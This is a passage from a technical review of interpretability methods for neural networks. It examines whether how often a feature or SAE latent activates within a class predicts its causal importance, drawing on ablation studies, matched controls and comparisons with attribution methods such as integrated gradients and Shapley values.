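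A version of this assumption goes back at least to *Network Trimming* (2016), a pruning method that deletes neurons whose output is usually zero. The argument is that such neurons can contribute very little to later layers or to the result. This works for choosing features to discard, since a feature that is never active has no effect, but it doesn't imply that a feature that is always active has a large effect.

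*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a correlation between frequency and average activation, and takes it as a sign that frequent features are more important. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a feature's contribution depends on its gradient as well as its activation. The paper's SAEs also keep a fixed number of the largest activations, so a latent with large values is selected more often by design.

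Among the most frequent features, contribution may instead fall as frequency rises. A feature that is equally active on every class does not help separate the classes, so training is unlikely to give it much influence on the margin between them. Such features are also the most frequent.

Molchanov and colleagues tested frequency directly in image classifiers. They removed each channel in turn and measured the change in the network's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. They then compared the ranking of channels by this effect with rankings by measures that require less computation, including frequency, the share of a channel's activations that are positive. The table shows the average rank correlations within layers for two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

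| Network and images | Frequency | Mean activation | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Frequency gives some information about a feature's causal effect in four of the five cases, but it is always the weakest of the three measures and is useless on ImageNet. One possible explanation is that the flower and bird networks, which started out as ImageNet classifiers, kept channels that were rarely active and no longer useful after the networks were adapted to a narrower task. Such channels are easy to find by counting activations.

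The results also vary by layer. In the VGG-16 network for birds, frequency's correlation with causal effect was 0.10 in the fourth layer and 0.65 in the last convolutional layer, where activation times gradient reached 0.77. This fits the idea that frequency predicts causal effect better close to the output. But all these figures pool the classes, so they don't directly test class frequency.

In language models the relationship can be negative. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared how often latents are active with whether they have a high causal score, using 20 SAEs of four designs. The overall rank correlation was 0.24, but their criterion, set in advance, was a correlation above 0.70. For three designs the correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarely active latents were more likely to score highly. The fourth design,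 which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, had a correlation of +0.74. The vision transformer study also uses this design.

Sarkar and Deka's score is the average absolute value of activation times gradient, so frequency is one of its factors. A negative correlation between frequency and the score suggests that a feature's contribution when active falls faster than its frequency rises. But the score only estimates causal effect. In their checks, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects of swapping in activations from other inputs, but 0.36 with the effects of zero ablation. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about estimated contributions than about the effects of ablation.

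### A worked example with zebras

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also notes that a network may use different pathways to classify images of the same class. If so, an average over the class can hide how the network classifies some of the images.

Suppose a network decides between "zebra" and "horse" using four features, each either active (1) or inactive (0). The margin of zebra over horse is

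$$0.5 \cdot \text{grass} + 3 \cdot \text{stripes} + 3 \cdot \text{crest} - 2$$

and the label is "zebra" if the margin is positive. The crest is the zebra's upright mane. Legs have a weight of 0. There are 100 zebra photographs in three groups, and the network labels all of them correctly.

| Photographs | Active features | Margin | Without stripes | Without crest | Without either | Stripes only |
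|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Legs, grass, stripes, crest | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 30 | Legs, stripes | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 10 | Legs, grass, crest | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

Because the margin is a weighted sum, the first-order estimate is exact here. Each feature's mean contribution is its frequency times its weight.

| Feature | Class frequency | Contribution when active | Mean contribution | Labels lost on ablation |
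|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 30 |
| Grass | 70% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Crest | 70% | 3 | 2.1 | 10 |

Legs are the most frequent feature and have no effect. Grass and crest are equally frequent, but the crest contributes six times as much.

Counting and then ablating selects only the stripes feature if a feature must be active on at least 80% of the photographs and necessary for the label of at least one. The grass and crest features are active on too few photographs. The legs feature is active on enough, but ablating it changes no labels.

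Stripes alone keep the label on 90 photographs, but ablating them removes it from only 30, because the crest is enough to keep the margin positive on the 60 photographs in the largest group. The 10 photographs in the smallest group have no active stripes feature, and the network recognises them by the crest, which the procedure has discarded. The explanation "The network recognises zebras by their stripes" is therefore false for those 10 photographs.

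Allowing two features doesn't help if we choose them by frequency. The two most frequent features are legs and stripes, and this pair does exactly as well as stripes alone: leaving them in place keeps 90 of the 100 labels, and ablating them removes 30. Stripes and crest have the highest mean contributions. Leaving these two in place keeps all 100 labels, and ablating both removes all 100.

Lowering the cut-off to 70% would let grass and crest pass the count. Grass would then fail the ablation test, and the procedure would correctly select stripes and crest. But the frequencies alone give no reason to prefer 70% to 80%. The sufficiency rate is more helpful, since a rate of 90% shows that stripes don't account for every photograph.

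The mean contribution of 2.7 for stripes averages 3 on 90 photographs with 0 on the other 10, so it can't show which photographs depend on the crest. Mean contributions also don't translate directly into the number of labels that change. Ablating stripes alone changes 30 labels and ablating the crest alone changes 10, but ablating both changes 100, because either feature is enough to keep the label in the largest group, as with the hen's comb and beak. In a real network, even the changes in the margin may not add up, since ablating several features together introduces what Zhang and Wang describe as extra terms for the interactions between features.

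### The sheepdog and the ball

Activity and importance also differ in a real network. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) examined how ResNet-101, a convolutional network, processes a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog. The most active channel responded to a ball, which they considered unimportant for recognising a sheepdog, and the second most active responded to a dog's head. They explain that an easily recognisable second object can strongly activate its own channels, and that later layers combine activations in complex, nonlinear ways.

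They proposed looking instead for the smallest set of channels that preserves the prediction, and used activation times gradient to make the search practical. The ball channel was not among the top five this method found. Most of the five responded to parts of the dog, such as its ears and head. One seemed to respond to white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the researchers until they looked at more photographs and realised that these sheepdogs have a white stripe between their dark eyes.

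There may be more than one smallest set. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended article with the same title, note that neurons sometimes have similar roles, which makes the selection partly random. For the largest group of zebras, for example, either stripes or crest would be enough.

The sheepdog example is about how strongly features activate on one photograph. Counting features across the whole class would probably have removed the ball, like the yellow and the net in the hen photographs.

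Liu and colleagues called the ball channel unimportant because balls aren't part of what makes a dog a sheepdog. But a network trained on many photographs of dogs playing fetch could well treat a ball as evidence for a dog. Their gradient-based selection supports their judgement, but only an ablation would have tested it directly, and they did not run one on this channel.

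## Ablation experiments on class-typical features

In 2018, two groups ran nearly the same ablation experiment on image classifiers and reached opposite conclusions about whether class-typical units matter. The units they studied were specific to a class rather than common in it, and neither group used SAEs. But their disagreement shows how much a feature's apparent importance depends on what researchers measure after removing it.

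### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether networks depend on units that respond mainly to one class, where a unit is a neuron or a whole channel. They computed each unit's average activation on every class and combined the averages into a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

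Here $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{rest}$ is the average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one class.

The index measures how specific a unit is to a class, not how common it is within that class. If a unit always has the same strength when active, that strength cancels out and the score depends only on how often the unit is active. A chicken-wire unit that is active on 10% of hen photographs and on nothing else scores 1. A beak unit that is active on 90% of hen photographs and 10% of all others scores (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A finding about selective units therefore may not hold for units that are common within a class.

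Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images of all classes together. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective channels were no more important than others. The researchers warned that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

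*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the ablations but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of the networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. Removing a channel that responds to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

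The two sets of results are compatible. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{all} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \Delta_c$$

Averaged over 365 classes, the 23-point drop on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points, and the 15-point drop on bedrooms lowers it by 0.04. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, removing a channel could wipe out accuracy on one class completely and still lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. If the removal instead lowered accuracy by one point on every class, overall accuracy would fall by one point, ten times as much. Measuring damage by overall accuracy therefore almost inevitably makes unselective units look more important. Zhou and colleagues found that removing less selective units caused larger drops in overall accuracy, while removing more selective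 units caused larger drops in the class they affected most.

For explaining why a network says "hen", the class drop is clearly the better measure, since a hen feature doesn't need to help with teapots. It still isn't a necessity rate, because it nets gains against losses. Let $A$ be the network's accuracy on the class before the ablation, $NR$ the necessity rate, and $G$ the share of the misclassified images that the ablation happens to correct. Then

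$$\Delta_c = A \cdot NR - (1-A)\,G$$

and so $NR$ is at least $\Delta_c / A$. If the network's accuracy on youth hostels was near its average of 50.6%, at least 45% of the youth hostels it had labelled correctly lost the label when one channel was gone.

Removing a channel always hurts one of the 365 classes most, and the largest of so many noisy changes can be big by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated everything back. Removing a real channel damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so the class-specific damage isn't only noise.

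A unit's activity is an imperfect guide to which class depends on it most. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would lose most when they removed the unit. On units from copies of the network that the classifier hadn't seen, it was right 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

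Removing several channels together had larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the channel whose loss lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five channels this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of channels made almost no difference. The result shows how few channels a class can depend on, though some damage is expected when the search picks channels for the damage they do.

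### Networks trained without selective units

An ablation can only test a network that learned its task with the unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that redundancy can also hide a unit's importance, as with the hen's comb and beak. They changed selectivity during training instead, by adding the average selectivity index to the loss:

$$L = L_{class} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

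A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy near its original level. In a network for CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet with the strongest reward.

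A network with selective units may still use them, even though networks can evidently classify well with few such units. The AlexNet that learned a bed channel depends on it to recognise youth hostels, even if another network could have learned to recognise them some other way.

A network can have selective features even when its single units have low selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of these combinations was nearly the same with and without the penalty. An SAE learns directions rather than single units, so its latents could well be class-specific near the output of a network whose individual channels are unselective.

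Training also affects how much damage an ablation does. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their AlexNet with dropout, which switched off half the channels of the last convolutional layer at random in every training step. Removing single channels from this version did much less damage to the worst-hit classes. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and found that the five with the best results on new images withstood ablation better than the five with the worst. A feature may therefore have a low necessity rate because the network learned to spread its evidence across many features, and rates from differently trained networks aren't directly comparable.

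### Keeping or removing a class's most frequent latents

The masking experiment with PatchSAE tests selection by frequency more directly. Lim and colleagues ranked the latents of each ImageNet class by their patch counts on training photographs and took the top $k$. They then ran CLIP up to layer 11, encoded the result with the SAE, set some latents to zero, decoded what was left and ran the rest of CLIP on it. They either kept only the class's top $k$ latents or removed only those. For comparison, they did the same with $k$ random latents and with the $k$ latents most frequent across the whole dataset.

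They measured zero-shot accuracy, meaning CLIP's accuracy on the 1,000 classes without any training on them in particular.

| Condition | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no SAE | 68.25% |
| All latents kept | 64.82% |
| All latents removed | 0.1% |

The second row is the reconstruction baseline, which is 3.4 points below the original. The third row is the score for always giving the same label, which is right for one photograph in 1,000.

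Between these extremes, accuracy rose as Lim and colleagues kept more of a class's top latents and fell as they removed more of them. Removing random latents, or the dataset's most frequent latents, made little difference until they removed many. They conclude that some latents carry information critical for telling classes apart, and that counting activations within a class narrows the search for them.

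These experiments are the strongest evidence for the proposal so far. The ranking used only activations and human labels, yet it found latents that CLIP's classifications depend on. The comparison with dataset-level latents is especially useful because removing those latents changes what the last layer receives on many photographs but does little harm to CLIP's classifications. Frequency alone evidently doesn't make a latent important. The damage from removing a class's top $k$ latents probably comes from those that are frequent in the class and less so elsewhere, although the top $k$ may also include latents that most classes share.

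The test that keeps only the top latents is harder to interpret, because the mask depends on the right answer. Each class has its own list, so someone has to know that a photograph shows a hen before choosing which latents to keep. The hen list keeps only what is typical of hens, so CLIP might answer "hen" even for a photograph that barely activates those latents, because the mask has deleted the evidence for everything else. A good check would be to apply the hen list to photographs of ducks. If CLIP began to call the ducks hens, the mask would be partly responsible for the classification.

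Removing the top latents doesn't reveal the correct class to CLIP in this way, but it does take away evidence for that class while leaving the evidence for its rivals. A test of necessity should do this, but the imbalance helps explain why removing dataset-level latents did so little damage. Removing those probably weakens the correct class and its rivals by similar amounts, so the order of the scores can stay the same.

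Average accuracy also hides differences between classes. A fall of 30 points could mean that every class lost 30, or that three classes in ten lost nearly all their accuracy and the rest were unaffected. Since a list of fixed length suits some classes better than others, the necessity rate for each class would be more informative than the average.

### The same features with different labels

Lim and colleagues also compared CLIP with a version adapted to particular tasks using MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs of its image and text encoders. Because the weights are the same, the researchers could use one SAE for both versions and check whether each class had the same typical latents in both.

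For a set of flower photographs, an average of 10.8 latents per class ranked high in both the original and adapted versions of the network, while only about 0.01 entered the top group after adaptation and 0.01 left it. Yet accuracy on these classes rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, so the two versions must classify at least 31.8% of the photographs differently. When the researchers kept the same number of top latents in each version, the adapted one was more accurate, regardless of which version they had used to choose the latents.

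Satellite images were the main exception. There, 6.9 latents per class ranked high in both versions and 4.1 were new, as accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%.

Lim and colleagues infer that adaptation mostly changes how CLIP connects features to classes, and only rarely which features it detects. For the flowers, a list of class-common latents would be almost identical for the two versions, so it can't explain why one classifies a photograph correctly and the other doesn't. Explaining the label also requires describing how later stages use the latents. Part of the difference between the versions may lie outside the image half, because MaPLe also changes the text half, and CLIP's label depends on comparing the two halves' outputs.

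### Later experiments on sets of features

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) reports a similar test on language models that classify text. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that learns to predict the model's labels from some of the SAE's latents. In one experiment, ClassifSAE extracted 20 latents from a model that sorts news articles into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

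They assigned each latent to the class with the highest ratio of class average to overall average,

$$s_c(j) = \frac{\bar{z}^{\,j}_c}{\bar{z}^{\,j}}$$

where $\bar{z}^{\,j}_c$ is latent $j$'s average activation on articles of class $c$ and $\bar{z}^{\,j}$ is its average on all articles. If the latent has the same strength whenever it is active, this ratio is its class frequency divided by its overall frequency. Within each class, they ranked the latents by average activation and removed the top 25%, 50%, 70% and finally all of them.

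Ablating ClassifSAE's latents reduced accuracy further and more steadily than ablating those of competing methods. Ablating an ordinary SAE's latents reduced accuracy comparatively little at first, but the effect caught up once a class's whole group was removed. Le Bail and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since latents that tend to be active together can substitute for one another until the last of them is removed. Similarly, the largest group of zebras in the earlier example kept their label as long as either stripes or crest remained.

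The experiment compares methods with one another, so it doesn't show what removing an equally large group of other latents would do. With 20 latents and four classes, each group is about a quarter of the latents, and removing any quarter of them might hurt performance.

This also may not support frequency-based selection, because ClassifSAE penalises latents that are active on more than 10% of the texts. Since the four news classes are equally large, a latent at that limit can be active on at most 40% of any one class. ClassifSAE's latents are therefore specific to a class without being very common in it, while the ordinary SAE's latents were active more than twice as often on average.

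Le Bail and colleagues also distinguish a latent's effect on all texts from its effect on the texts that activate it. Under zero ablation, the effect on all texts equals the effect on activating texts multiplied by the latent's frequency, as with mean contributions. In the largest model they tested, removing a single ClassifSAE latent changed on average about 18% of labels where it was active, against 16% for the ordinary SAE. But the ordinary SAE's latents were active on 42% of texts and ClassifSAE's on 10%. Multiplying these averages suggests that removing an ordinary latent changed roughly 7% of all labels and removing a ClassifSAE latent roughly 2%. Which method finds the more important latents therefore depends on whether importance is measured over all texts or only over those that activate the latent.

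The largest drops in image classifiers come from an experiment that selects features for one image at a time. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start with neurons whose activation on the image is in the top 1% compared with other images. They set each of these neurons to zero to see which neurons in the next layer respond. They keep the strong connections between neurons that also tend to be active on the same images, then repeat the process from the connected neurons to build circuits that span several layers. Finally, they remove all the neurons in an image's circuits and, as a control, the same number of random neurons.

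| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin-T | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |

On average, these three vision transformers lost 33.85 points without the circuits and 0.81 without the random neurons. For CLIP, the losses were 38.4 and 2.4 points. The circuits clearly contain much of what the networks need, but the method did not use frequency within a class to choose them. It started with neurons that are unusually active on one image, and had already used ablation to decide which others to include. Selecting neurons by how often they are active across the class would discard some of them.

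In convolutional networks, Kwon and colleagues added another control by removing the same number of neurons from outside the circuits. They measured the networks' output scores on 100 images. In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the average score from 17.2 to 6.4, while removing random neurons lowered it to 15.7 and removing neurons from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. Random sets can include a few circuit neurons, which may be why removing random sets lowered the score slightly more.

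In one of their examples, which resembles the sheepdog and the ball, a network had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Setting the neurons of a ball-related circuit to zero raised the score for the correct breed. Because the researchers removed these neurons instead of judging by what activates them, they could show that the ball did affect the decision here.

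### Single latents in an aircraft classifier

Removing one latent at a time gives very different results. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to recognise 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the network's last feature layer. Sharma chose eight latents that were easy to interpret, such as ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Three of them looked extremely class-specific, because the top 50 activating image patches for each came from a single family (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8).

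Sharma tested each of the eight latents on the 50 patches that activated it most, where it should be most likely to matter. Removing the latent from the whole image lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for a random latent. Removing the latents one at a time never changed a prediction, so each has a necessity rate of zero on these images.

When Sharma blurred a three-by-three block of patches around the place where the latent was most active, 22.0% of the predictions changed, compared with 4.5% for a block elsewhere in the same image. The correct class's score fell by 4.5, about 46 times as much as when Sharma removed the latent. The latents were therefore most active in parts of the image that the network needs, but each carried only a small part of the evidence from those parts.

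Other latents probably supplied enough evidence by themselves. Self-repair by later components is an unlikely explanation, because little more than averaging over positions and a final classifier follows this layer. Sharma reaches a similar conclusion and proposes removing related latents in groups. An analyst who tested class-typical latents one at a time would have rejected all eight, so a test of necessity should also remove them in sets.

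It isn't clear how large those sets need to be. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a task in which the language model Gemma-2-2B names the country a city is in. An intervention replaces part of the model's representation of Paris with the corresponding part for Tokyo, to make it answer "Japan" for Paris without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there. An automatic search for the smallest set of latents needed for this intervention selected 12,900 latents in one SAE, 3,654 in another and 2,828 in a third. All three SAEs had about 65,000 latents and covered the same layer of the same model. This task isn't ordinary classification, but these sets are far larger than a list of the ten most frequent latents, and their size varies greatly with the SAE.

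Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's outputs, measuring each against the reconstruction baseline. Few latents changed the outputs in the same direction every time. A necessity rate can't show this variation. If removing a latent changes the label of some hens to "duck" and others to "teapot", the rate counts all of them as lost labels, although the latent may have a different function in each group.

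### Why random controls are too weak

Several of these experiments compare ablating the chosen features with ablating random ones, which has almost no effect. This is almost inevitable for sparse latents. Only about 0.3% of PatchSAE's latents are active on any one vector, so of 100 latents chosen at random, 0.3 will be active on average. The rest are already at zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing. The same applies to the random latents in Sharma's experiment.

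Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 100 are active on a typical hen photograph. Removing the 20 most frequent hen latents, each active on 90% of hen photographs, takes away 18 active latents per photograph on average. Removing 20 random latents takes away 0.2, so an analyst would need to remove about 1,800 random latents to match this.

A comparison with random latents shows that removing active latents has a larger effect than removing inactive ones, as expected. It is particularly weak support for selecting latents by frequency, because class-common latents are active by definition. Removing them would have a larger effect than removing random ones even if all active latents were interchangeable and losing any 18 of them made the network fail.

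Neurons are less extreme, because fewer of them have exactly zero activation. But the starting neurons of Kwon and colleagues' circuits are unusually active on the given image, so ablating a circuit probably still removes much more activation than ablating random neurons.

A matched control removes this difference in activity. The analyst pairs each latent on the list with another that activates about as often and as strongly, then ablates these partners instead of the listed latents.

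| Labels lost after removal of | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 selected latents | 60% | 60% |
| 20 random latents | 1% | 1% |
| 20 matched latents | 55% | 5% |

The random control alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes, but the matched control can. In the first outcome, removing almost any 20 matched latents would break the classification, so the selected ones are hardly special. In the second, the network depends on the selected latents in particular.

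Even equal frequency and strength don't guarantee an equal disturbance. Removing a set $S$ changes the layer's activation vector by

$$\Delta h = -\sum_{s \in S} z_s d_s$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of latent $s$ and $d_s$ its direction in the dictionary. Take 18 active latents with activations of 1 and directions of length 1. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the change has a length of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the length is $\sqrt{18 + 18 \cdot 17 \cdot 0.3}$, or about 10.5. Latents typical of one class may well point in similar directions, in which case removing them would move the layer much further than removing unrelated latents of the same strength. A careful control should therefore match the length of the total change as well.

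The older experiments partly avoided this problem. The dataset-level latents in PatchSAE are active on many photographs, although they may be active less often or less strongly on hens than the latents on the hen list. Almost every image has some activation along the random directions that Zhou and colleagues used, so ablating those directions also removes some activation.

Matched controls can be hard to find if the list contains the most frequent latents, because no others are equally frequent. The analyst can instead start with a larger pool. If 40 latents are active on at least 80% of hen photographs, for example, the analyst can list the 20 most class-specific ones and draw the controls from the other 20. Alternatively, the analyst can remove other active latents from each photograph until the layer has changed by the same distance as it does when the listed latents are removed.

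A matched control tests only whether the selected latents matter more than others of similar frequency and strength. If frequency and strength alone made latents important, the matched latents would matter just as much, and we would expect the first outcome in the table. The second outcome means that something else sets the selected latents apart, such as their specificity or the weight that later layers give them. It supports the claim that the network depends on these latents, but not the claim that their frequency is evidence of this.

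To test frequency itself, an analyst would hold strength constant and compare latents from different frequency bands, for example those active on 90%, 60% and 30% of hen photographs. Ablating the most frequent band will probably change more labels in total because its latents are active on more photographs. The analyst would learn more by comparing the effects only on photographs where the latents are active, as in Le Bail and colleagues' second measure. If those effects are about equal across the bands, frequency indicates how often a latent matters but not how much it matters when it is active.

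## Frequency compared with attribution methods

Counting active features does not measure how much each one contributes to the class score, whereas attribution methods estimate this. Attribution methods also keep much of the computational savings that counting has over ablating latents one at a time, because a single backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back through the network, gives scores for all of a layer's latents. Saving computation relative to ablation is therefore no reason to prefer counting to attribution, and any such preference has to be justified by the features that counting selects.

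### How attribution methods score a feature

The simplest score is the contribution from the first-order estimate, activation times gradient. For latent $j$ on input $x$ and class score $M$, it is

$$A_j(x) = z_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}$$

Because this uses the gradient at a single point, it can miss a latent that helped to raise a score that then levelled off.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path instead. The path starts at a baseline $b$, often zero for every latent, and runs in a straight line to the actual activations $z$:

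$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (z_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}\big(b + \alpha(z-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of $(z_j - b_j)\,\partial M/\partial z_j$ over all latents. Adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x) = M(z) - M(b)$$

This property is called completeness. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points. For example, Sahoo and Mishra use 50 in GRAFT, their attribution method for graph networks.

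Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the latents in the set $S$ keep their activations and all others sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of a latent is its average effect on $v$ over all orders in which an analyst could put the $n$ latents back:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

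where $N$ is the set of all latents. Shapley values are complete too, but an exact calculation needs the score for $2^n$ sets of latents, so researchers mostly use approximations. The best-known family of these is SHAP.

The methods can disagree even on the two small networks with a comb latent and a beak latent. The hen score is $\min(1, \text{comb} + \text{beak})$ in the network where either latent is enough, and $\max(0, \text{comb} + \text{beak} - 1)$ in the network where both are needed. The table shows what each latent receives under each method when both activations are 1 and the baseline is zero.

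| Measure | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the latent is ablated alone | 0 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first network, activation times gradient misses both latents, as single ablations do. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each latent half the credit, which is consistent with both taking part. But these two methods give the same scores for the second network, because completeness forces the scores to add up to 1 in both cases. An analyst who saw only those scores couldn't tell whether the comb could substitute for the beak. Ablating the latents separately and then together would show whether it could.

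If the class score is a weighted sum, as in the zebra example, all these methods give each feature the same score, its weight times its distance from the baseline. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) derive this identity and check it numerically for a linear classifier.

### From single inputs to a class profile

To describe a class, an analyst averages each feature's scores over the class's examples. For activation times gradient, this average equals the feature's class frequency multiplied by its mean contribution when active.

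The analyst also has to decide whether to average signed scores or absolute values. GRAFT picks ten examples per class that lie far apart in the network's internal representation, computes integrated gradients for each, and averages the absolute values. Sahoo and Mishra state that the resulting profile keeps completeness on average, but only signed scores do. If two features contribute +3 and −2 to an output of 1, their signed scores add up to 1, while their absolute values add up to 5. Absolute values also hide whether a feature counts for or against the class.

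Taking the median score instead of the mean effectively tests how common a word is, because a word scores zero for any scientific paper that doesn't contain it. With ten papers, the median is zero for any word that appears in fewer than five, so using the median acts like a frequency cut-off of about 50%.

Sahoo and Mishra compared the mean and the median on Cora, a set of papers linked by citations, by keeping only the top 20 features per class and measuring the network's accuracy. Accuracy was 0.793 with the mean and 0.338 with the median. On CiteSeer, another citation network, it was 0.673 and 0.358, but the median did slightly better on a small set of university web pages. Few words appear in half of all papers on a subject, so requiring features to be that common probably discards most of what these networks use, though the visual features of hens may be more regular than a field's vocabulary.

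Attribution profiles also depend on which examples go into them. When the researchers drew the ten Cora examples at random, two top-20 lists for the same trained network shared only about six features on average. Counting takes little enough compute to use every example, and an analyst with enough compute for the gradients should do the same with attribution.

### Input features in graph networks

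GRAFT makes the most direct comparison between attribution and frequency, but it measures the frequency of input features in the training data, not of features inside the network. Sahoo and Mishra selected features by each method and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on each selection. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and, for attribution, the spread over five runs.

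| Dataset | Attribution | Frequency | All features | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.496 ± 0.028 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.785 |
| Squirrel | 0.271 ± 0.009 | 0.185 | 0.281 | 0.315 |
| Cornell | 0.724 ± 0.027 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.751 |
| Actor | 0.356 ± 0.004 | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.323 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.708 ± 0.027 | 0.784 | 0.881 | 0.935 |
| Photo | 0.686 ± 0.033 | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.895 |

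Attribution gives a better classifier than frequency on four datasets and a worse one on two. The difference is clear on Squirrel and Actor, where attribution is better, and on Coauthor-Physics, where frequency is better. On Cora, Cornell and Photo, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

Sahoo and Mishra call this the cleanest test of whether GRAFT finds discriminative features, and it may be. A good score shows that the selected features carry a lot of information about the classes, which is a property of the data, but the network may not use those features. On Actor, the logistic regression even beats the network whose features it is supposed to reveal.

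The researchers also tested the selected features on the graph networks themselves. They kept only the top 20 features and measured accuracy, then removed those 20 and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Dataset | Kept: attribution | Kept: frequency | Kept: random | Removed: attribution | Removed: frequency | Removed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
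| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.057 |
| Computers | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 | 0.306 | 0.284 | 0.048 |
| Squirrel | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

Both methods do far better than chance on most datasets, and they score about the same in the test that removes features. Attribution has a larger lead on PubMed and Computers in the test that keeps features, but that lead is uncertain. The paper labels the comparison as a single training run, yet the attribution figures equal its averages over five runs. In the single run, attribution scored 0.775 on Cora, so if the frequency figure of 0.773 comes from that run, the two methods scored almost the same there.

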